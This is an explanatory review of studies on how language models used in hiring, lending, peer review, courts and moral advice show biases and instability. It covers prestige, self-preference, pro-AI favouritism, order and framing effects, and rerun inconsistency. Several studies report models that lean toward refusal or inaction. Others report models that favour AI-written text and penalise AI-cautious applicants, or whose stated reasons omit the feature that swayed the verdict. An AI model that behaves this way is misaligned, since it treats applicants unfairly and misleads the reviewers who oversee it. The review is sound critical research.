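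Most comparisons ended in a tie, with the share ranging from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 97% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the ratings differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to highly ranked universities in about 15% of comparisons and to lower-ranked ones in about 6%. Some of these differences changed the decision on a paper. QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when they were attributed to a highly ranked university and 17.5% when they were attributed to a lower-ranked one.

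Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average score, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each possible score before writing its rating. This average can shift even when the printed rating stays the same. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons for accepted papers, compared with 4.3% for printed ratings. The researchers call this a hidden bias. It could matter if an institution used the averages to rank papers, but the percentage counts any difference of 0.01 or more, so it is a poor measure of the size of the preference.

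Most models also rated a paper higher when its author was a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate, or had 100 publications in top venues rather than none. Some reviews openly took the author's affiliation into account. In one, Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

Human reviewers also respond to prestige. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for people at top institutions. Neither model study had human reviewers judge the same papers, so it is unclear whether a model would reduce or increase a journal's existing bias.

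Removing the author's name and affiliation from the file doesn't always stop a model from recognising the author, just as a person may recognise the work from a conference. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers after the researchers had removed the names, because drafts or press coverage were in its training data. It stopped only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. A funder can't do that to a live application, so well-known applicants may stay recognisable.

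### When a preference is an error

Howell and colleagues argue that any effect of prestige in their experiment must be bias, because the papers were identical and prestige therefore carried no information. The identical text proves that the affiliation caused the change, but not that prestige was uninformative. A reviewer with only one version cannot tell from the text how carefully the author ran the experiments, and a laboratory's reputation might help with that. The better argument is that a journal that has decided to judge papers on their content has ruled out reputation, whether or not it is informative.

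Whether a preference is an error therefore depends on what the institution is trying to find out. A bank wants to know who will repay a loan, so it can check whether graduates of famous universities repay more often than other applicants with similar income and business plans. If they don't, extra points for prestige are a mistake. Business loans had the largest prestige effect of the five fields that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested, at 0.28 points.

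Repayment data can't settle who should get something when two people have equal claims. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) gave five models this kind of choice. Each model played a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. The requests differed only in the country they came from, with one from the Global North and the other from the Global South. "Global South" is a loose term for mostly poorer countries, although the list the study used also included Qatar and Singapore.

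They ran about 307,000 prompts, presenting each pair of countries in both orders. The last column estimates what each model would do if the two countries had the same income per person.

| Model | Chose the Global South researcher | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
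| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large commercial models mostly chose the researcher from the poorer country. They picked researchers from Ethiopia and Rwanda in nearly every comparison but seldom picked those from Qatar. The two small open models favoured researchers from the Global North even when the countries' incomes were equal. AlDahoul and colleagues can't say why the small models chose differently, because those models differ from the large ones in training text and post-training as well as size.

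They call helping the poorer country "a defensible tie-breaking rule", and many universities might agree. But no university chose this rule, and one that switched from Claude to a small model running on its own laptops would get nearly the opposite rule without anyone deciding to change it. Claude was also inconsistent. It declined to choose in 3.3% of cases, typically saying that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory, and chose in the rest.

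The rule also relies on a factual guess that a person from a poor country has less access to research. This is often true, but a scientist at a well-funded institute in Kigali may have a better library than a student at a struggling college in Greece. An institution that wants to help those in need could ask applicants what they can already access and tell the model to use their answers. Nobody has yet tested whether that would stop these models from using nationality.

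An audit that presented requests one at a time would have missed this preference. In a pilot that did so, the models approved every request. The preference appeared only when they had to turn someone down, as a funder with a fixed budget must.

### Résumés and descriptions written by models

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their applications, and employers use similar models to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models prefer their own writing. They had models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common, using the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

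The preference score is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one. After adjustment for length, tone, grammar and similar features, GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it chose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. The other large models scored at least 67%, while one very small Llama model showed no such preference.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool held five people's résumés in two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the screening model, and the model picked four. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Applicants in a real pool also differ in experience, which would probably weaken the effect.

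When the model had only polished the applicant's own summary, as many people use chatbots to do, the preference was weaker but still strong in most models.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern outside hiring. They had models recommend one of two products, or one of two scientific papers, with one description written by a person and the other by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description up to 88% of the time. A later version of the study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

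### Separating self-preference from quality

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Laurito and colleagues tested this by asking research assistants to choose between texts without knowing who had written them. The assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 88% of the time, so quality is unlikely to explain the model's preference. For papers, the assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time and GPT-4 chose them 77% of the time. The researchers call this result inconclusive because the abstracts may have been better. The human sample was small, and the assistants were not real customers.

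Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge pairs of summaries, one written by a human and one by a language model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even when the raters thought the human one was better. This is the most worrying result in the study, although each rater saw only 30 pairs.

Much of this effect looks like a preference for the way language models write in general, so "self-preference" may be the wrong name. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it preferred DeepSeek's. In the product test, Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's descriptions about 95% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. For a job applicant, using a chatbot at all may matter more than using the same one as the employer.

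Studies that compare models' answers with one another also find less favouritism than earlier work claimed. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues looked at questions on which a model's answer was worse than another model's. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge the answers, and may pick its own by chance. So they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from a third model and had it judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

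On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 43.5% and the difference was 22.9 points, so a good deal of the apparent self-preference remained after this comparison. In their introduction, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but they use the same number for something else in their abstract, so it is better not to rely on the exact share. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that several leading models are good at distinguishing good answers from bad ones but still show a pronounced self-preference, which uncertainty alone would not explain.

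In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without using prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and the others 3.79, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers found no remaining self-preference once they accounted for quality and for how strictly each model scored, and left out two models that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings.

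The labels did affect the scores. The same kind of selection averaged about 4.9 when the prompt called it "your own selection" and 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. An institution should therefore avoid telling an assessor model who or what wrote a text. But this experiment removed the writing style that probably drives the résumé results, so it is little reassurance about those.

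Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary cut the preference from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote brought GPT-4o's figure down to 30%. But adding two models that chose at random would halve any preference of the main model, including its preference for the better candidate, and the small models may have been doing little more than that. A panel of larger models might share the bias, especially if they come from one developer, since earlier work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that models can favour text from their own family.

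An employer could avoid much of the problem by not showing the model the summary. The work history contains the facts, and few jobs require people to write well about themselves.

### Favour towards AI as a subject

Models may also favour AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models in three ways. In one test, they asked for five recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. They acknowledge that this measures prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

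The models also estimated salaries for 2,004 real jobs. The estimates were 11.0% too high for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for similar jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the recorded wages in the matched pairs differed by only 2.7%. The recorded wages were "prevailing wages", an official standard rate, so some of the gap could be real if employers pay AI specialists further above that rate than they pay other staff.

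The remaining test avoids that difficulty. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials particular university programmes had awarded. Relative to the actual counts, their estimates were about 28% more inflated for AI programmes than for neighbouring computing programmes. None of these tests had a model judge an applicant, but such inflated estimates could mislead a careers service or a university planning its courses.

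In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés so that the same applicant trusted AI, was cautious about it, used it without taking a side, or didn't mention it. Seven models then chose between two versions at a time.

All seven models favored the trusting version over the cautious one, by 42 to 81 percentage points. The more reliable pattern was a penalty for caution, even though the cautious applicants wrote professionally about checking results and keeping people in charge. The trusting version had no consistent advantage over the version that took no side, so "nepotism", which suggests a reward for loyalty to AI, doesn't fit the results well. The gaps were this large partly because the versions were otherwise identical. When different candidates competed, their qualifications limited the effect.

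Mao and colleagues then simulated company boards. GPT-4o played directors with each attitude and voted on 154 business proposals, some with a fatal flaw such as a breach of regulations. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, and cautious boards approved 14.9%. Mao and colleagues argue that biased hiring could produce careless organisations that hand more decisions to AI. The simulation is weak evidence for this because it shows how GPT-4o acts when a prompt tells it to trust AI, and real directors who like AI may still read the proposals.

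As a remedy, they had GPT-4o score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record the applicant's attitude to AI in a field that didn't count toward the score. This cut the trusting version's lead over the one that didn't mention AI from 81 to 14 points. The version that took no side still led the cautious one by 78 points, almost as much as before. The scoring may have discarded relevant information, since the habit of checking a machine's work is a skill in many jobs. An employer that values it would have to list it among the criteria.

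## Order, wording and moral framing

A model's verdict can also depend on choices that carry no information about the applicants. An employer comparing two candidates has to choose which to list first, how to word the question, and how many times to run the model. These choices can affect which candidate the model favors, especially when the two are closely matched.

### Which candidate comes first

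*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested the effects of gender, ethnicity and order on 24 kinds of decision. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative policy institute, published the study in January. In half of the decisions, the model chose who would receive a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and in the other half, who would suffer a loss, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation.

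Language models wrote the documents for each decision, such as application letters and managers' reports. Twenty models then chose between two people, each described in one document. Every pair appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped, so a better document helped the man once and the woman once. The gender tests produced about 24,000 choices for benefits and as many for losses.

| | Chosen for a benefit | Chosen for a loss |
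|---|---|---|
| Woman chosen over man | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Woman chosen, with names but no gender field | 54.1% | not reported |
| First-listed person chosen | 57.2% | little or no order effect |

Most of the models favoured women for benefits, and the preference was significant in every scenario except the two medical ones. For losses, the gap was significant in only one scenario, a relationship conflict in which models blamed the man more often.

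Ethnicity mattered much less. Across all their choices about benefits combined, the models chose White candidates slightly less often (an association of 0.035, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect). The difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field but kept the names. For losses, no model showed a significant difference.

Coming first therefore helped a candidate about as much as being a woman did, and an audit of gender alone would have missed it. Rozado appears to have swapped the labels but not the documents, so if the stronger document came first, it did so both times. The effect of this should roughly even out over hundreds of pairs, although swapping the documents as well would have been a cleaner test. The models also had to choose one candidate, even when both documents were equally good. Rozado cites an earlier résumé study in which the preference for women appeared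 in paired choices but not when models judged each résumé alone.

Other models lean toward the second candidate. All four that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. An employer therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed number of points from the first candidate's score. It can instead run each pair in both orders and accept the result only if the same person wins twice. If the winner changes, the model's choice depends on the order, and a person should decide. A list of 30 applicants has too many orders to try them all, but a few random ones would show which places in the ranking stay the same. An audit for bias should also test more than one order.

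### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *PNAS*, 2025) compared people's moral choices with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first experiment gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. Others set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

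People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger form of this bias, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were.

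Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no". If a roommate needs help while someone is on an important call, the question can be worded as whether to leave the call and help or as whether to stay on the call. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

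An institution could trigger either bias by accident. A model that leans toward "no" will refuse too many claims if a benefits office asks "Should we approve this claim?" and too few if the office asks "Should we refuse this claim?" A preference for inaction could also favour people who already receive a benefit over new applicants with equal need, because stopping a payment and starting one both require the office to act.

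The biases toward inaction and toward answering "no" probably come from post-training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Both biases were strong in the chatbot version but not in the base model or in Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, but it may not apply to other developers' chatbots, which are trained differently.

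*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested a wider range of models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model is asked whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model is asked whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

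The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Larger models had lower shares within each of three families. In Llama 3.1, for example, the share fell from 49.1% in the small version to 11.0% in the large one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17.9%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's low share understates its inconsistency, because it also answered "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs, which is just as contradictory.

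An institution should expect lower rates than these on ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed. On a random sample from the same pool, their eight main models averaged about 17%, compared with 30% on the chosen dilemmas. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions.

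Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making the models reason before their final answer. The table gives the average for the eight models.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
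| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Arguing against their first answer made the models less consistent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered may use its later reasoning to justify that answer. An institution should therefore ask for the reasoning before the verdict, and check that this helps with its own model. Stating a principle first helped on average, but it raised the small Llama model's share of double "no" answers from 49.1% to 89.6%.

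### Words, labels and scales

A model's choice between "yes" and "no" can be influenced by the wording of the question, the order of the options and the words "yes" and "no" themselves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in 1.35 million requests to ten frontier models about 20 moral dilemmas. Some requests asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. The study also reversed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

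Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test, 0.91 toward "no" on a scale where 1 would mean that the wording decided every answer. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a bias toward whichever option came last accounted for the other 0.21.

GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning had almost no bias in the same test (0.08), but with the neutral labels it leaned strongly toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed (0.42). In the ordinary test, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out. An auditor who only reversed the question would have rated Luna among the best of these models. The bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found therefore varies between language models, and some newer ones lean the other way.

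Wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. When a model clearly favoured one answer to a dilemma, it usually gave the same judgement however Huang asked. Reasoning removed much of the largest bias, moving Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. But models don't always reason when asked to, and at the low reasoning setting Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1% of requests.

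Huang's most useful remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the decision. Two classifier models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 such responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. An institution could use this method and send unclear answers to a person. It would need to test the method first, because real cases don't always offer two clear courses of action as these dilemmas did.

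Asking for numerical scores is another option. Huang had the models rate each course of action from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, under several wordings, and the ratings were much more stable than the yes-or-no answers.

The same score can correspond to different decisions in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff on a 0–100 scale that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. A résumé with a score of 60 could therefore be a yes from one model and a no from another. An employer that changes models but keeps its old cutoff may reject many more people without intending to. Roy and colleagues recommend running a small pilot for each job to set the cutoff.

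### Running the same case again

Institutions often set a model's temperature to zero in the hope of getting the same verdict every time. Before it writes each word, a model gives every possible next word (strictly, each fragment of text) a score *z*. The program turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is the temperature. When T is 1, the program picks words at random according to these probabilities. As T gets lower, the highest-scoring word gets more of the probability, and at zero the program always picks that word.

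In theory this makes the output repeatable, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A cloud service processes many customers' requests together, and the way it groups them can change the order of the additions. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word, so the verdict may change too.

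Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists this and differences in hardware as likely causes, but did not test either. The September study had four models compare pairs of answers to the same question, ten times each at temperature zero, and measured how often their verdicts changed. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

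Gemini's changes were mostly in a minority of comparisons, where about 40% of its verdicts flipped. They had little effect on its overall ranking of the ten systems that wrote the answers, and the top places stayed the same in every run. This stable ranking is reassuring for someone who wants to know which system is best on average, but less so for a job applicant whose file gets a single verdict.

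Grading against a list of criteria can be even less stable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Luna made 82 such judgements twice and gave the same answer both times on 71 of them (86.6%). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that setting the temperature to zero cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% in GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% in GPT-4.1-mini.

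The instability can be much greater in hard cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals on which the judges had split two to one. Each model read o1's summary of the facts and each side's best arguments, then said who should win. Each model answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 did not always pick the same winner on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

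A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently each time. A reader who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that another run might favour the other side.

Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model favours one party in 70% of runs. Two people with identical cases would then get different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If each received the majority verdict of five runs, that would fall to about 27%. A three-to-two split among the runs also shows that the case needs a person's attention.

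A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions 12 times each. It gave the same answer every time on 25 questions, but four of those answers were wrong. At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely next word, which may be the start of a common mistake. This setting can also hide uncertainty, because a model that leans only slightly toward refusing a claim may refuse it every time. Runs at a higher temperature would show how close the decision was.

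### Whose moral views the answers resemble

Even a stable moral answer may reflect some communities' values better than others'. *Omissive Bias* (2026) compared 27 models' answers to ethical questions with what survey respondents expected. The models mentioned religion less often than respondents expected, and the gap varied by subject. They were more likely to mention it on abstract questions about death or meaning than on questions about grief, marriage, family conflict or addiction, where many people rely on it most.

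A hospital ethics committee could therefore receive advice on a dying patient that leaves out what matters most to the family. The researchers don't argue that models should hold religious values, and a model can mention that the family might hold them without doing so itself. The committee could ask the family about its beliefs and include them in the file.

The language of the question can also affect a model's answer. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) asked models whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes strongly, and the same model's preferences varied between languages. An agency that accepts claims in two languages should check that a translated file gets the same verdict as the original.

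However, such comparisons are sensitive to how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers. They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models match human morality no longer hold. The driverless-car study labelled its options "1" and "2", so some of the differences it found between languages may come from how the models handle those labels. The study is good evidence that answers vary with language, but weak evidence that a model shares the morals of any particular country.

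### Models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o follows the law regardless of how sympathetic the defendant is, as judges are supposed to. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. In a simulated war crimes appeal, the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

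Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students in the same experiment had behaved the same way, while the federal judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The evidence on human judges is limited. All 31 judges decided the same case, with only about eight judges for each of the four versions of the file. An updated version, *Judge AI* (2026), reports 14 further tests on a wider set of models. In 12 of them, the model decided more like the students than the judges. The other two were tests of GPT-4.1, one at each temperature setting. The effect of sympathy varied between models, so a court could not assume that a new model would ignore it.

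*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested models on versions of a dispute over which jurisdiction's law should apply, each with a legally correct answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were right half the time, and their decisions most resembled those of human judges.

These experiments mostly test whether a model applies a rule that is already clear. The wording of the prompt has more influence when the model has to decide what an unclear rule means. Suppose a city bans new restaurants on a street and someone wants to park a food truck there. A lawyer could ask a model whether people would normally call a food truck a restaurant, or whether the ban was meant to cover food trucks. Judges have long disagreed about whether ordinary usage or the law's purpose should count for more, and the lawyer takes a side in that disagreement by choosing which question to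 ask.

Coan and Surden (2025) warn that choices built into a language model's analysis can easily go unnoticed because the result looks neutral. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models are not yet fit to help judges interpret contracts and statutes, partly because the models are unreliable.

Some changes to a prompt matter less than they appear to. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* varied how many legal judgements a model had to return at once and in what order. One of these changes altered 15 of 90 answers from a small Qwen model, correcting nine of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed five to seven answers, about as many as the six to nine it changed when the researchers repeated the same request.

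### How much consistency is worth

Defenders of these tools can reply that framing sways human judges too, and the war-crimes experiment supports this claim. If a sympathetic description moves a judge more than precedent does, a model that ignores the description may treat defendants more equally. Consistency also lets people predict how a rule will apply to them, and a mistake that occurs in every similar case is easier to find and correct than an occasional one.

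Others think judges are sometimes right to depart from the rules. A *Washington Post* column, quoted in UChicago Law's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the result may show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. The experiment can't show which, because it measured what influenced the judges' decisions, not whether those decisions were better. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support human judgement rather than try to replicate all of it.

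Models can also agree more because they drop a legitimate view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models and human examiners grade essays from the Thai bar exam. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, three leading models scored 0.77 and the examiners scored 0.36. But the examiners disagreed partly because the marking rules didn't cover some points. On these points, 22 of 26 models adopted the reading held by most examiners, and none consistently adopted the minority's.

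For an exam, this may be an improvement, since a candidate's result shouldn't depend on which examiner reads the essay. In a court the loss could be more serious, because a dissent sometimes later becomes law. An institution could use a model for the points its rules already settle and send the rest to people, who can then write a rule for the next case.

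## What stated reasons and human reviewers miss

Institutions that worry about bias and inconsistency usually ask the model to explain each verdict and have a person approve the result. These safeguards catch some mistakes, especially factual ones that a reader can check against the file. But a model's stated reasons can leave out the feature that changed its decision, and reviewers often follow a wrong recommendation when it looks well supported.

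### Why a stated reason can be incomplete

The reasons a model writes before its verdict can affect that verdict, as they did on the moral dilemmas, but they may leave out some of what influenced the model. For example, an applicant's religion might make a model slightly more likely to approve a loan and also more likely to call the applicant's debts manageable. A reader would then see only a reasonable argument about debt.

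A reviewer can detect the omission in that argument only by changing the applicant's religion and running the file through the model again. Reading the argument more carefully wouldn't reveal it, because close cases often have good arguments on both sides. A legal expert found nothing unsound in the contradictory answers that models gave to the same appeals.

### An automated search for unstated biases

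Someone running a matched-application test has to choose which features to change, and may not think of the one that matters. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the features. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The method needs only the models' answers, so a customer without access to their internal signals could use it too.

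The program first sorts the files for a task into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formally the applicant writes. It also writes instructions for adding each feature to a file, removing it, and recognising it in a model's stated reasons. Another model checks whether the edits change anything else, and this check removed 42% of the proposed features.

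The tested model then judges some of the original files. If it cites a feature in more than 30% of its reasons, the program drops that feature, because the stated reasons already reveal it. For each remaining feature, the program makes two versions of every file, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite, and the tested model judges both.

A feature counts as an unstated bias if the decisions that flip when it changes lean significantly in one direction, by McNemar's test, and the model cites the feature in at most 30% of those cases. The program ignores the model's reasons where the decision didn't flip, because those cases give no evidence that the feature changed anything. Calling an applicant's gender irrelevant counts as citing it, but just repeating that she is a woman doesn't.

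### Testing many features without false alarms

Testing many features produces false alarms. Suppose the program tests 50 features that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of features, so the program accepts a result only if chance would produce it less than 5% / 50 = 0.1% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm across all 50 tests to about 5%.

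The program also saves money by testing in stages. It starts with 20 files from each group and doubles the number each time, stopping early if the result is already clear. But checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant one, so the early checks use a much stricter threshold:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

Here *t* is the share of files used so far, Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z* is the value that matches the final threshold. For a final threshold of 0.001, *z* is about 3.29. Halfway through, the program divides this by √0.5 to get 4.65, so the result must be one that chance would produce less than about 3 times in a million. By the last file, the threshold has relaxed to 0.001.

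The program can also stop testing a feature early. Once at least 25 decisions have flipped, it simulates the remaining tests and drops the feature if the chance of a significant result is below 1%. Together, the two stopping rules cut requests by about a third.

### What the search found

The table shows how many of the seven models had each unstated bias, and the size of the shift in percentage points. A dash means the search reported none.

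| Feature favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Black or other minority applicant | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Good English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |
| Spanish language ability | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

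The gender and race results point in the same direction as those for most recent models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The language results demonstrate the method better, because an audit limited to race and sex would have missed them.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion flipped its decision. In one pair, the applications differed by a single sentence about religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

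Some of the flips were probably random, which makes the low citation rate a little less damning. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives about 350 flips, around 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance caused all 130 flips against the minority religion and an equal number in its favour, religion changed only about 90 decisions. Claude cited religion in about 43 of the 350 cases. Even if all 43 were among those 90, it failed to cite religion in more than half of the decisions that religion changed.

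A model with a dash in the table may still be biased. The program found no unstated biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, largely because Grok mentions demographics so often that the program dropped most of those features. It cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its original answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, which a reviewer could at least see and object to. In loans it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counts that as a citation, so it would drop the feature even if the applicant's background had affected the decision.

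On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unstated biases as a related model without that training.

### How far to trust the search

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular features. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. In another 40 tests, they told the model to state its bias openly, and the program correctly excluded all of these biases. Biases that nobody instructed a model to have are probably weaker, which would make them harder to find. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, all five runs found a gender bias, four found a preference for good English, and none contradicted another.

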